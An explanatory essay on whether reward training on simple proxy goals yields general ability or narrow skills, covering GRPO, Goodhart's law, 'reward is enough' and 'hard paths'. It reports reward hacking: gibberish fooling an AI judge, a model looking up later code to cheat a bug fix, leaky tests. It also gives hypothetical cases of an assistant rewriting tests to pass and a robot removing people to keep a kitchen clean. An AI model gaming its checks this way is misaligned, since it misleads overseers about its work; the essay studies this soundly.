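# Does training on simple proxy goals produce general capability or narrow goal-directed behaviour?

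## How training by reward works, and what "general" and "narrow" mean

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial intelligence system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and the training process adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have used this method to build programs that master Go and the video game StarCraft II, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The scores usually depend on something simple, such as whether the program won, whether the code passed its tests, or whether the final answer matched a stored answer.

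Researchers disagree about whether training on simple proxy goals produces a system that can think in general or one that is good at meeting those goals and little else. The answer depends partly on how training works and partly on how one defines "general".

### Environment, policy, rollout and reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces the basic parts of training by reward with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The environment is the world in which the system acts and receives its score, here the room with its heater and its rate of cooling. The policy is the rule that turns what the system observes (the temperature) into what it does (heater on or off). The reward is +1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A rollout is one complete attempt, such as a night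 of switching. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rollouts, training makes the policy more likely to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because those choices tend to come before reward.

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish environments from tasks in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a survey of more than 2,000 publications. They use "environment" for the possible situations, the possible actions and the laws that connect them, and "task" for the reward and the starting and stopping conditions. One maze can then be used for many tasks, such as finding the exit or patrolling the corridors. Most of the literature uses "environment" for both, but the distinction helps separate different kinds of generality.

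With a language model, the policy is the model itself. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a mathematics question, the environment is little more than the question and the answer check. For models that work as agents, the environment can be elaborate. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build environments. They describe a code repository where the task is to fix a bug and the grader runs the tests. They also describe imitations of Airbnb and Excel, where a model clicks and types to produce a result that a program can check.

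### The policy gradient and GRPO

Most reward training of language models rests on one formula, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable numbers, of which a language model has billions, and $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the policy earns. The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move $\theta$ to make that action more probable. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the action turned out than the average from that situation. Training multiplies this gradient by the advantage, adds up the products over a rollout and averages over many rollouts. This makes an action more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse.

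The derived formula has no term for how the environment works, because the environment's response to an action does not depend on $\theta$. The people running the training therefore need only attempts and scores, not a theory of why an attempt succeeded. This makes the method very widely applicable, but it also means that nothing in the formula distinguishes a good reason for success from a bad one.

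The advantage still has to come from somewhere. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward is on its way. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced a cheaper substitute called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model answers the same question $G$ times, and the training process compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of its siblings:

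$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ then receives the same advantage $A_i$. (Full versions also cap the size of each step, and some penalise drift away from the starting model.)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question from Lambert's textbook, "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", and three of them end in the correct answer, 77. A program gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. The update makes every token of the three correct attempts more likely and every token of the other five less likely.

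The advantages depend on how hard the question is for the model. If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so rare successes are reinforced most strongly. If all eight had succeeded or all eight had failed, the model would have learned nothing from the question, because the attempts would not have differed in reward. Reward can strengthen a success only after the model has reached it by itself, so several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want tasks on which a model succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

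### Sound reasoning and lucky shortcuts

Suppose one of the three attempts that reached 77 counted 9 as a prime and forgot both 2 and 7. The mistakes cancel, since 3 + 5 + 9 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 = 77. That attempt gets the same +1.29 on every token as the two sound ones, including the tokens where it counts 9 as a prime. An attempt that listed the primes correctly but made a mistake in the last addition gets −0.77 on every token, including those in the correct list.

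*ContextRL* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, reports a similar real case in which a model misread a picture of two repelling magnets as showing attraction, but still picked the right option. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the same complaint in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describing learning from one number at the end of a long attempt as "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may try several wrong approaches before it finds the answer, he said, and the update then reinforces the wrong steps along with the right ones.

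The complaint is correct about any single rollout. It is weaker as a claim about what happens over thousands of them, because sound reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts whose reasoning is sound, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does. For large groups with reward standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantages under GRPO are

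$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose half the rollouts on the prime-number question use sound reasoning and succeed 60% of the time, while the other half use unsound reasoning and succeed 15% of the time. The mean reward is again 0.375. One in five rewarded rollouts reached the right answer through unsound reasoning, and each of these still gets +1.29. But averaged over successes and failures, sound reasoning gets about +0.46 and unsound reasoning about −0.46, so sound reasoning becomes more common.

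The result depends on $\alpha$ being larger than $\beta$. If a shortcut reaches the right answer more often than the model's attempts to work it out, the same calculation favours the shortcut. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) come close to showing this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, with eight responses per question, and added to each prompt a remark that another person had suggested a particular option. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Presumably so small a model was right less often when it did the arithmetic itself, so following the suggestions earned more reward.

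The same work gives a general expression for this kind of side effect. If $s$ measures how strongly an output shows some trait, and $\omega$ is the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability, then the update changes the average level of the trait by the covariance of the two, $\text{Cov}(\omega, s)$. Evolutionary biologists call this result the Price equation. It implies that a trait increases when it is positively correlated with reward, whether or not it helps earn that reward.

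How often training rewards unsound reasoning varies in practice. Wen and colleagues had a second language model check the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and found that reward training made answers with correct reasoning more frequent. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) looked at questions that combine text and images, and found that training on correct answers raised accuracy. However, the share of answers that were both right and supported by the reasoning did not change, because the gain came from right answers with inconsistent reasoning, which became much more common. Multiple-choice image questions are probably easier to guess than competition mathematics, which would make $\beta$ larger, though neither study tests that explanation.

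### How reward training fits into a modern language model

Unlike the thermostat, a language model does not start training by reward with a random policy. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model has a great deal of knowledge but no particular habit of answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common in its training text.

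Developers then usually fine-tune the base model to imitate examples of good responses to instructions. After that, they train it with two kinds of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and the result determines the reward, as in the prime number example. For code, the check is typically a set of tests that the submitted program has to pass.

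The relative importance of these stages has changed quickly. In Lambert's account, RLVR was a small final step on about 10,000 prompts in Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024. In DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, it was the core of the training process. Several developers now train separate specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, then distil them into one model that learns to reproduce their behaviour. DeepSeek V4 combined more than ten specialists, and Kimi K3 combined nine.

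A language model already has broad abilities before training by reward begins, so the reward may contribute little to its breadth afterwards. A model that does well at many subjects may also have learned them through many separate rounds of narrow training, so its range alone does not show that any one round taught it something general.

### Why nearly every reward is a proxy

A chess program is rewarded for winning, which is also what its designers want. Most rewards are proxy goals, simple measurable targets that stand in for what the designers want. Even the thermostat's reward is a proxy, because the purpose of heating a room is to keep people comfortable, and a heater that blew warm air straight at the sensor would get full reward in a cold room. Similarly, passing tests is a proxy for good software, and a correct final answer is a proxy for a correct solution.

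A proxy can stay close to the real aim for a long time and then diverge from it when optimised hard. Lambert describes the usual course of this over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the proxy while the true objective first improves and then gets worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

Reward models and AI judges are the weakest proxies, because a network with billions of parameters will misjudge some unusual inputs, and a policy can find them. Karpathy told Patel about a training run in which a language model graded solutions to mathematics problems and the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", and the judge gave them full marks.

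Checks by a program are more robust, but Lambert's view that models are fairly resistant to over-optimisation where such checks exist seems too optimistic as a general claim. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking, meaning high scores without the task being solved, as the most important quality of an environment. For example, a model asked to fix a bug can cheat by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured how much undeserved reward an ordinary set of programming tests gives. Among rollouts that earned a reward, 8.82% passed the tests in use but failed a stricter set. Of those, 47.57% (with an uncertainty range from 36 to 61%) were definitely wrong programs, and the rest had other explanations, such as faults in the stricter tests. Wrong code therefore made up roughly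 4% of all rewarded rollouts, which is low enough for training to work but still gives bad habits some reinforcement.

### Three meanings of "general"

People who ask whether reward makes a system general may be asking about any of three abilities.

The most modest kind of generality is handling new instances of a trained task. For example, a model that practised adding up the primes below 20 can also add up the primes below 50, or a robot that learned to grasp a cup under one kind of lighting can grasp it under another. In Luo and colleagues' terms, the task stays constant while details of the environment change. Failure here means the system has memorised its training cases or relies on incidental features of them. Such failures are common. Luo and colleagues note in their survey that the performance of agents with superhuman scores on one benchmark can collapse after minor changes to it.

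Handling new kinds of task is harder. An example would be a model trained on mathematics getting better at finding faults in a legal argument. Researchers use the word "transfer" for improvement on kinds of task that were not part of training, and people often use "general intelligence" to mean a great deal of transfer.

A system can also be general in the sense that it learns new tasks quickly. Suppose two systems are given the rules of an unfamiliar card game and each plays twenty rounds. Both may start badly, but one that plays well by the twentieth round is general in a way that a test of first attempts would miss. The measure here is how much experience the system needs. Training aimed directly at this ability is called meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn.

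"Narrow" is ambiguous in the same way, and a system can be general in one of these senses and narrow in another. A chess program can handle positions that no one has ever played, but it can't play draughts. People also draw the lines between these senses in different places. *DeepSeekMath* applied reward training to English mathematics questions only, and the model's score on one set of Chinese school mathematics questions rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. The paper classes the Chinese questions as out-of-domain, but someone interested in general intelligence would more likely call them new instances of the same task. Both descriptions are defensible, so it is worth checking what a test changed before accepting a claim that training "generalised" or failed to.

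### What a system can do and what it pursues

These three abilities concern the results a system can bring about across different situations, not the result it pursues. A system pursues a result, in the loose sense used here, if its behaviour tends towards that result and keeps doing so when circumstances change. A thermostat pursues a temperature in this sense, which does not require it to want anything.

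Lambert makes a related distinction between overfitting and over-optimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task, which is a failure of ability. An over-optimised model gets better at the proxy, even on fresh examples, but the proxy doesn't quite match the intended goal. More varied examples can cure overfitting, but they don't correct a flawed proxy.

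Ability and goal can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Pursues what its designers intended | Pursues something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow ability** | A chess program that plays to win and can do nothing besides. | A cleaning robot, lost outside the one flat it trained in, that tips out its bin to collect the same dirt again. |
| **Broad ability** | A coding assistant that copes with unfamiliar programs and repairs the fault the user reported. | An equally able assistant that aims only to make the tests pass, and rewrites a test when that is easier than repairing the fault. |

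If honest repair were always the easiest way to pass the tests, the two coding assistants would earn the same reward and be hard to tell apart during training. They would behave differently only where their aims call for different actions. Neither assistant has to be pursuing reward itself. In the usual set-up, the grader scores the answer after the rollout ends and training uses that score to update the model, so the model that wrote the answer never sees the score. Reward determines which behaviour becomes more likely, but we can only learn what the resulting policy aims at, if anything, by observing it in new situations or examining its internal workings.

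### Three views

One view is that in a demanding enough environment, a system can keep scoring well only by learning to think in general ways. The strongest form of this view is the "reward is enough" hypothesis. Another view is that reward mostly builds local skills, which work in one environment and carry over little to others. On this view, environments that lead to general intelligence are rare, which is Richard Ngo's "hard paths" hypothesis. A third view is that the same training can give a system both general ability and a wrong goal. This results in goal misgeneralisation, where the system keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it for something other than what its designers intended.

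The "reward is enough" and "hard paths" hypotheses make opposite predictions about the rows of the table. Goal misgeneralisation concerns the columns. Someone who expects reward to produce general ability has more reason to worry about it, because a wrong goal matters most in a system that can act on it almost anywhere.

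## The case that reward can produce general intelligence

Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be "understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Researchers had usually defined a separate problem for each ability, such as labelling objects for perception or parsing sentences for language, with its own measure of success. Silver and colleagues argued that maximising one simple reward could require all of these abilities, as long as the agent (the system that acts) lived in a complex enough environment.

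### From one reward to many abilities

Suppose a squirrel's only reward is not being hungry. Nuts come in different shapes, lie on branches or in soil, and disappear under snow. To stay fed, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places, remember them, and mislead other squirrels that would steal the nuts. It therefore needs perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social intelligence, although it isn't rewarded for any of these directly.

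The second example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which a person judges by inspecting the kitchen occasionally. The robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones despite clutter and glare. It also has to follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and it has to persuade young children to make less mess.

The reasoning is the same in both cases. A rich environment puts many different obstacles between the agent and its reward, and each obstacle takes some ability to overcome. Any behaviour that earns the maximum reward must therefore show all of those abilities.

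Silver and colleagues propose that ordinary rewards, chosen for other purposes, would be enough to produce general intelligence. The claim would be trivial if designers could pick a special reward for each ability, such as a point for every grammatical sentence. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, or build a company that quarries pebbles. They also suggest that the exact choice of reward may matter little, since a squirrel that maximised its survival time instead of its food would need much the same eyesight and memory.

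They explain general intelligence in the same way. A fruit-eating animal meets a new tree every day, and may also face an injury, a drought or an invading species. It has to apply what it learned earlier to each new situation, without anyone dividing its life into labelled tasks. An agent with unlimited memory could look up the best action for every situation in a huge table. Real agents have limited memory, and a person born in the Arctic needs different knowledge from one born in Africa, so an agent has to learn as it goes. A test of first attempts would miss this kind of generality.

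### What the best agent would have, and what training would find

This argument concerns an agent that already earns as much reward as it can. Silver and colleagues treat whether any training process would produce such an agent as a separate question. Their hypothesis covers any agent that does well, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They also conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments will, in practice, develop sophisticated intelligence. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments.

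The pebble collector shows how much the two claims can differ. Training can easily improve the agent's grip, because a better grip brings in more pebbles the same day. Starting a quarrying company would bring in far more, but early steps such as signing a lease bring in none for months. Training cannot reinforce running a company if the agent never starts one, so it may produce an agent that is only very good at picking up pebbles on a beach.

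Silver and colleagues partly answer this by noting that an agent can learn from more than the reward itself. With many methods, the agent learns to predict future reward from its current situation, so arriving at a beach full of pebbles counts as progress before it picks one up. An agent can also learn to predict its surroundings and plan with those predictions, or learn by watching others. These methods make distant rewards easier to reach, but an agent may still not reach them in an environment as complicated as the real world.

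The main evidence in "Reward is Enough" is AlphaZero, which received a reward of 0 until the end of each game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In Go, it learned openings, local fights, territory and safe play when ahead from this reward alone, and combined them better than programs with a separate component for each. When DeepMind applied the same method to chess, it learned a different set of abilities. The method is therefore general, but each trained policy is narrow, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such games are far narrower than the environments animals face.

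### Long streams of experience and large collections of small worlds

Language models have since acquired broad abilities mainly by predicting human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) acknowledge these models' "sweeping level of generality" but think that human data will run out as a source of further progress, because it doesn't contain discoveries that no one has made yet. They predict that "a new generation of agents will acquire superhuman capabilities by learning predominantly from experience."

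Such agents would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations. Their rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, rather than from a person judging whether an answer looks good, as often happens today. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep for months and keep adjusting its advice. Like the squirrel, these agents would learn from long, varied experience, but they could start with what people already know.

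Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe its goal as a "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, with no pre-training or imitation. The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* put the company's value at $5.1 billion in April 2026, when it had no product or revenue. A generally capable system of this kind would be much stronger evidence for the 2021 conjecture than a language model, because its breadth could not have come from human text.

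The large laboratories are betting on a different approach, in which they train a base model in many environments where a program or another model can grade the result. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. Most single tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Early environments covered mathematics and coding, and demand is now growing for ones that cover office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and longer jobs that span several programs.

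The hope is that training on many tasks will form general habits, because those habits earn reward across tasks. Reading error messages carefully earns reward in hundreds of tasks, so training reinforces it far more often than a trick that works in only one spreadsheet. Barber and Denain quote Karpathy, who wrote that models trained on many checkable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". One of their interviewees wanted tasks similar enough to draw on common skills. Varied tasks may also teach a model how to learn new ones. If Ngo's "easy paths" hypothesis is right, and environments that lead to general intelligence are common, a large collection of environments would probably include some.

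The laboratories' purchases are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories choose tasks that are valuable and easy to measure, and office work is both. A company that expected only narrow skills would buy practice in customer-record software for the same reason. Dwarkesh Patel has also questioned whether a system that learned in a general way would need so much rehearsal. Another founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, so not everyone who builds environments expects every checkable task to produce general ability.

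### What a generally competent agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a more precise argument in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals in an environment must have learned a predictive model of that environment. This bears on an old dispute about whether intelligent behaviour needs an internal model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it does not, because the world is its own best model.

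People use "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the term's meanings. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Someone who knew all these probabilities could simulate the environment.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other, and the probabilities of moving between states given each action never change. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

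The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance any policy could have. Its behaviour then determines an estimate of every transition probability. If the true probability is $p$, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

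For a transition with a true probability of 0.3 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent handles goals of depth 100, and about 0.02 at depth 1,000. For a rare event with probability 0.001, however, the permitted error at depth 1,000 is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about how often the event happens.

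The proof works by offering the agent bets and watching which one it takes. Suppose a machine starts 30% of the time when a robot presses its button. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can flip a green switch and then have the machine start at most $r$ times in ten presses, or flip a red switch and then have it start more than $r$ times in ten presses. The robot has to choose a switch before its first press, so a competent robot chooses the bet that is more likely to succeed.

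| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ starts (green) | Chance of more than $r$ starts (red) | Better switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The robot changes from red to green at $r = 3$, so we can infer that the machine starts about three times in ten. We learn this from the robot's first action alone, without seeing it press the button. More presses give a finer estimate, and we can repeat the procedure for every transition in the environment. The bets are meaningful because we assume that the robot can always get back to the button and that the machine's chance of starting stays the same.

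A less competent robot's choices are less informative. If it only has to do half as well as the best policy, it could change switches anywhere from $r = 2$ to $r = 4$. With a thousand presses, however, the close bets would all lie in a narrow band around 300, and picking the wrong switch outside that band would almost certainly lead to failure. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle very deep goals.

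The result depends on the agent having long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state need not have a world model. It can pick the action most likely to produce the desired state without an estimate of that probability.

They tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the agents' world models. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The result therefore seems to extend to agents that fail on some goals, at least in a very small world.

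Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two switches would do at least half as well as the best policy, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that for agents that do not act at random, simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between several starts in a row and several failures in a row.

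The extension to agents that see only part of their environment is stranger, because such an agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. The goals have no deadline, so after choosing a switch the agent can wander at random until it happens to press the button. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if agents were penalised for taking too long, and that it fails in some cases where the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state. Most practical agents have deadlines and limited views, so it is uncertain how far the theorem applies in the real world.

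The proof by Richens and colleagues needs few goals, which is its most useful detail for the case that reward produces general ability. It uses about $n$ simple bets to recover a transition, and the resulting model contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal in the same environment. Simple tasks can therefore require broad knowledge, which is close to what Silver and colleagues claimed about the squirrel.

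But the theorem assumes an agent that already accepts and achieves many different goals. A chess program that can only try to win is not such an agent, and the proof doesn't show that training on a single reward would produce one. Silver and colleagues argue that a rich environment breaks one goal into many subgoals, which would fill this gap, but they support this step only with examples. The model also covers only one environment. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to changed environments requires knowledge of cause and effect that isn't needed to pursue new goals in the same environment.

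### Whether one number can be enough

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) objects to reducing everything an agent should care about to a single number. Suppose a self-driving car has three possible policies. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a balanced one scores 4 for each. However we weight speed against comfort, one of the first two policies gets a weighted average of at least 5, while the balanced policy gets 4. A passenger could reasonably prefer the balanced policy, but an agent that maximises a weighted average would never choose it.

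This is a sound objection to weighted averages, and Silver and colleagues mention weighted combinations as a way to represent several objectives. But a single reward need not be a weighted average. If the car's reward, given at the end of the journey, were the lower of its two scores, the balanced policy would earn the highest reward. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a single number cannot represent some strict priorities, such as putting any gain in safety above any gain in speed. With a finite number of possible outcomes, though, a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking.

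Their argument about changing goals is harder to answer. If a passenger's priorities change, an agent that has learned from separate scores for speed and comfort can adapt almost at once. An agent trained only on the total has little information to adapt with, because it cannot distinguish how much came from each. Animals seem to work more like the first agent, with separate drives for hunger, thirst and pain whose importance changes with circumstances.

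However, Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution, which optimises only for reproductive fitness, produced animals with many drives. They also accept that an artificial agent might develop its own internal rewards, but think it is more practical for designers to build in several objectives. The remaining disagreement is mostly about efficiency and safety, and does not rule out a simple reward producing general intelligence, perhaps very inefficiently.

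### Whether a simpler solution would earn the same reward

Silver and colleagues wrote that maximising cleanliness must give the kitchen robot all the abilities on their list. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, answers, "No, it must not." The robot could keep the kitchen clean for ever by getting rid of the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, people would have to tell it in advance what it must not do, which would put human intelligence into the set-up.

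This is a serious objection to the robot's goals, but a robot that could do all that would be very capable, so it does not show that the training failed to produce intelligence. A milder version of the example is a stronger objection to the claim that reward produces ability. A robot that threw away the crockery and locked the kitchen door would need no conversation, no tact with children and very little memory. The claim holds only if no easy solution scores as well as the intelligent one.

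Silver and colleagues could reply that their robot's reward comes from a human inspector, who would give an empty kitchen a low score. That reply probably works, but only because it relies on the inspector's judgement. The environments that laboratories buy also rely on human judgement, because fixing a grader that misses shortcuts depends on someone who understands the task.

Glukhov also distinguishes optimisation from invention. He argues that an optimiser could find the method of sending a message several times to correct errors, but that no agent trained on a single reward could invent the far more efficient codes that modern data storage uses. He gives no proof of this limit, and AlphaZero's new opening sequences in Go suggest that reward can lead a system to ideas its designers did not supply.

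### How much the designers build in

Herbert Roitblat argues in *Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, July 2021) that the hypothesis is circular. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success at achieving them, then saying that maximising reward produces intelligence explains nothing. This objection is fair for the most abstract wording of the hypothesis, but it does not apply to the claim that a reward for food or pebbles, in a particular kind of world, would lead to memory or language, because that claim could turn out to be false.

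Roitblat also argues that reward can select among behaviours but cannot create them. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of the game, a way to represent the board, a method for searching through moves and itself as an opponent. It never had to learn that it was playing a game, or that players take turns. Roitblat concludes that much of the credit belongs to the people who reduced Go to a problem that a system could solve by maximising reward, and that a general intelligence would have to do this for itself.

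In a comment below the article, a reader replies that no one expects learning to start from nothing, and that evolution, itself a kind of selection by reward, built the structures animals are born with. This defends the hypothesis as an account of nature, but it is less useful for predicting what a few months of training will do, since evolution took place over billions of years and across an entire planet.

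With language models, most of what is built in before reward training comes from the base model. The model can produce any text, so designers no longer have to list the available moves as they did for Go. But a useful line of reasoning that turns up once in a million attempts will almost never appear in a group of 64 or 128 attempts, so how much reward can add depends heavily on what the model already does occasionally.

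## The case that reward produces narrow skills

Training may teach the pebble collector to grip well without ever leading it to start a quarrying company. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind around that time, generalised this concern in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020). He argued that few environments may lead training towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as people do across a wide range of tasks, and that the rest mostly lead to narrow skills.

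### Two questions about a loss landscape

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does in training, so a policy that earns a lot of reward has a low loss. We can picture each setting of the network's adjustable numbers as a point on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground. Training takes small steps downhill using only the slope at the current point, so it can end in a hollow, called a local minimum, even when there is much lower ground beyond the next ridge.

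Ngo asks how much better general agents perform in the environment than narrow ones, which is how much lower they lie in this landscape. Ngo also asks how easily training reaches them, which depends on whether the slopes point towards them and how deep the hollows are on the way. According to the easy paths hypothesis, general agents do far better in many environments, and downhill paths lead to them. According to the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among complicated ones made up of many separate tasks, so designers would have to add particular features to keep training from stopping at specialised skills. The candidates Ngo mentions include agents that set one another harder and harder problems, realistic simulations and certain types of human feedback.

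Suppose a network trains on sums of two two-digit numbers, of which there are 8,100. It can memorise them one by one, and each one raises its score slightly. It could instead learn to add columns and carry, which would work for numbers of any length. But a half-learned carrying procedure may give hardly any right answers, so small improvements from a random start may never lead to the complete one. Even the complete procedure would score no higher than memorising every sum. If the network were too small to store all 8,100 sums, carrying would score higher than memorising, but training might still fail to find it.

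Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the essay for the Alignment Newsletter that month, pointed out that the hard paths hypothesis can be true even if a general agent would do best in most environments. Silver and colleagues' argument about the squirrel is about what the best possible agent could do. Someone could accept it and still think training will rarely find such an agent.

### What chess, Go and StarCraft required

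Ngo's main evidence is the history of AI. People once thought that playing chess well would take general intelligence, and they had similar hopes for Go and StarCraft. In each case researchers built a system that played extremely well and was useless for anything else. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for computers, and vice versa. Ngo suggests that anyone who believes a new set of tasks will require general intelligence should ask how their position differs from that of the earlier researchers.

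The history is strong evidence that people are bad at judging how much generality a task needs. It is weaker evidence about training on large collections of tasks, because each of these systems trained on one game with fixed rules, and skills for other tasks don't help a system that only plays Go.

Ngo also gives a reason to expect the same of larger collections of tasks. Training scores a policy on particular tasks. The score doesn't measure how the policy would do on kinds of task it hasn't seen, so training has no principled way to prefer a policy that would do well on them. More tasks help, but no collection will come near covering everything people want an AGI to do. Regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training cases, probably helps too. But Ngo notes that we know little about how far it moves a network towards the breadth of humans, who can do mathematics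 despite never having evolved for it.

In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, Ngo described when narrow skills stop being enough. In a narrow domain, a system can memorise rules of thumb or store everything it needs in its parameters. If it has to cope with many environments, learn from very little data or act coherently for weeks, memorisation is no longer enough and it needs a way to "get more out of less". Easy paths to general capability are therefore most likely in environments that make these demands. It is hard for designers to know when the demands are heavy enough, since a system may still be able to handle a few hundred tasks by learning a separate trick for each.

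### What human evolution can tell us

Evolution looks like a counterexample, because selection for reproductive fitness produced general intelligence even though nobody designed our ancestors' environment to produce it. Selection also produced drives that differ from fitness.

Ngo answers that this observation is subject to a selection effect. Suppose a thousand planets have animals on them. General intelligence might evolve on nine hundred of the planets or on only one, but in either case, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Our own existence proves that a suitable environment is possible, but it doesn't tell us how lucky we were. (Some philosophers hold that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which would give the easy paths hypothesis some support. Ngo doesn't discuss this view.)

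The details of our history could still be informative. Finding nothing unusual about our ancestors' environment would favour easy paths to general intelligence. Ngo thinks we are far from that position, and lists possible contributors to our intelligence: large social groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, the detection of people who break norms, dexterous fingers and a flexible voice. If general intelligence needed all of these together, it would be hard to design an environment that produced it.

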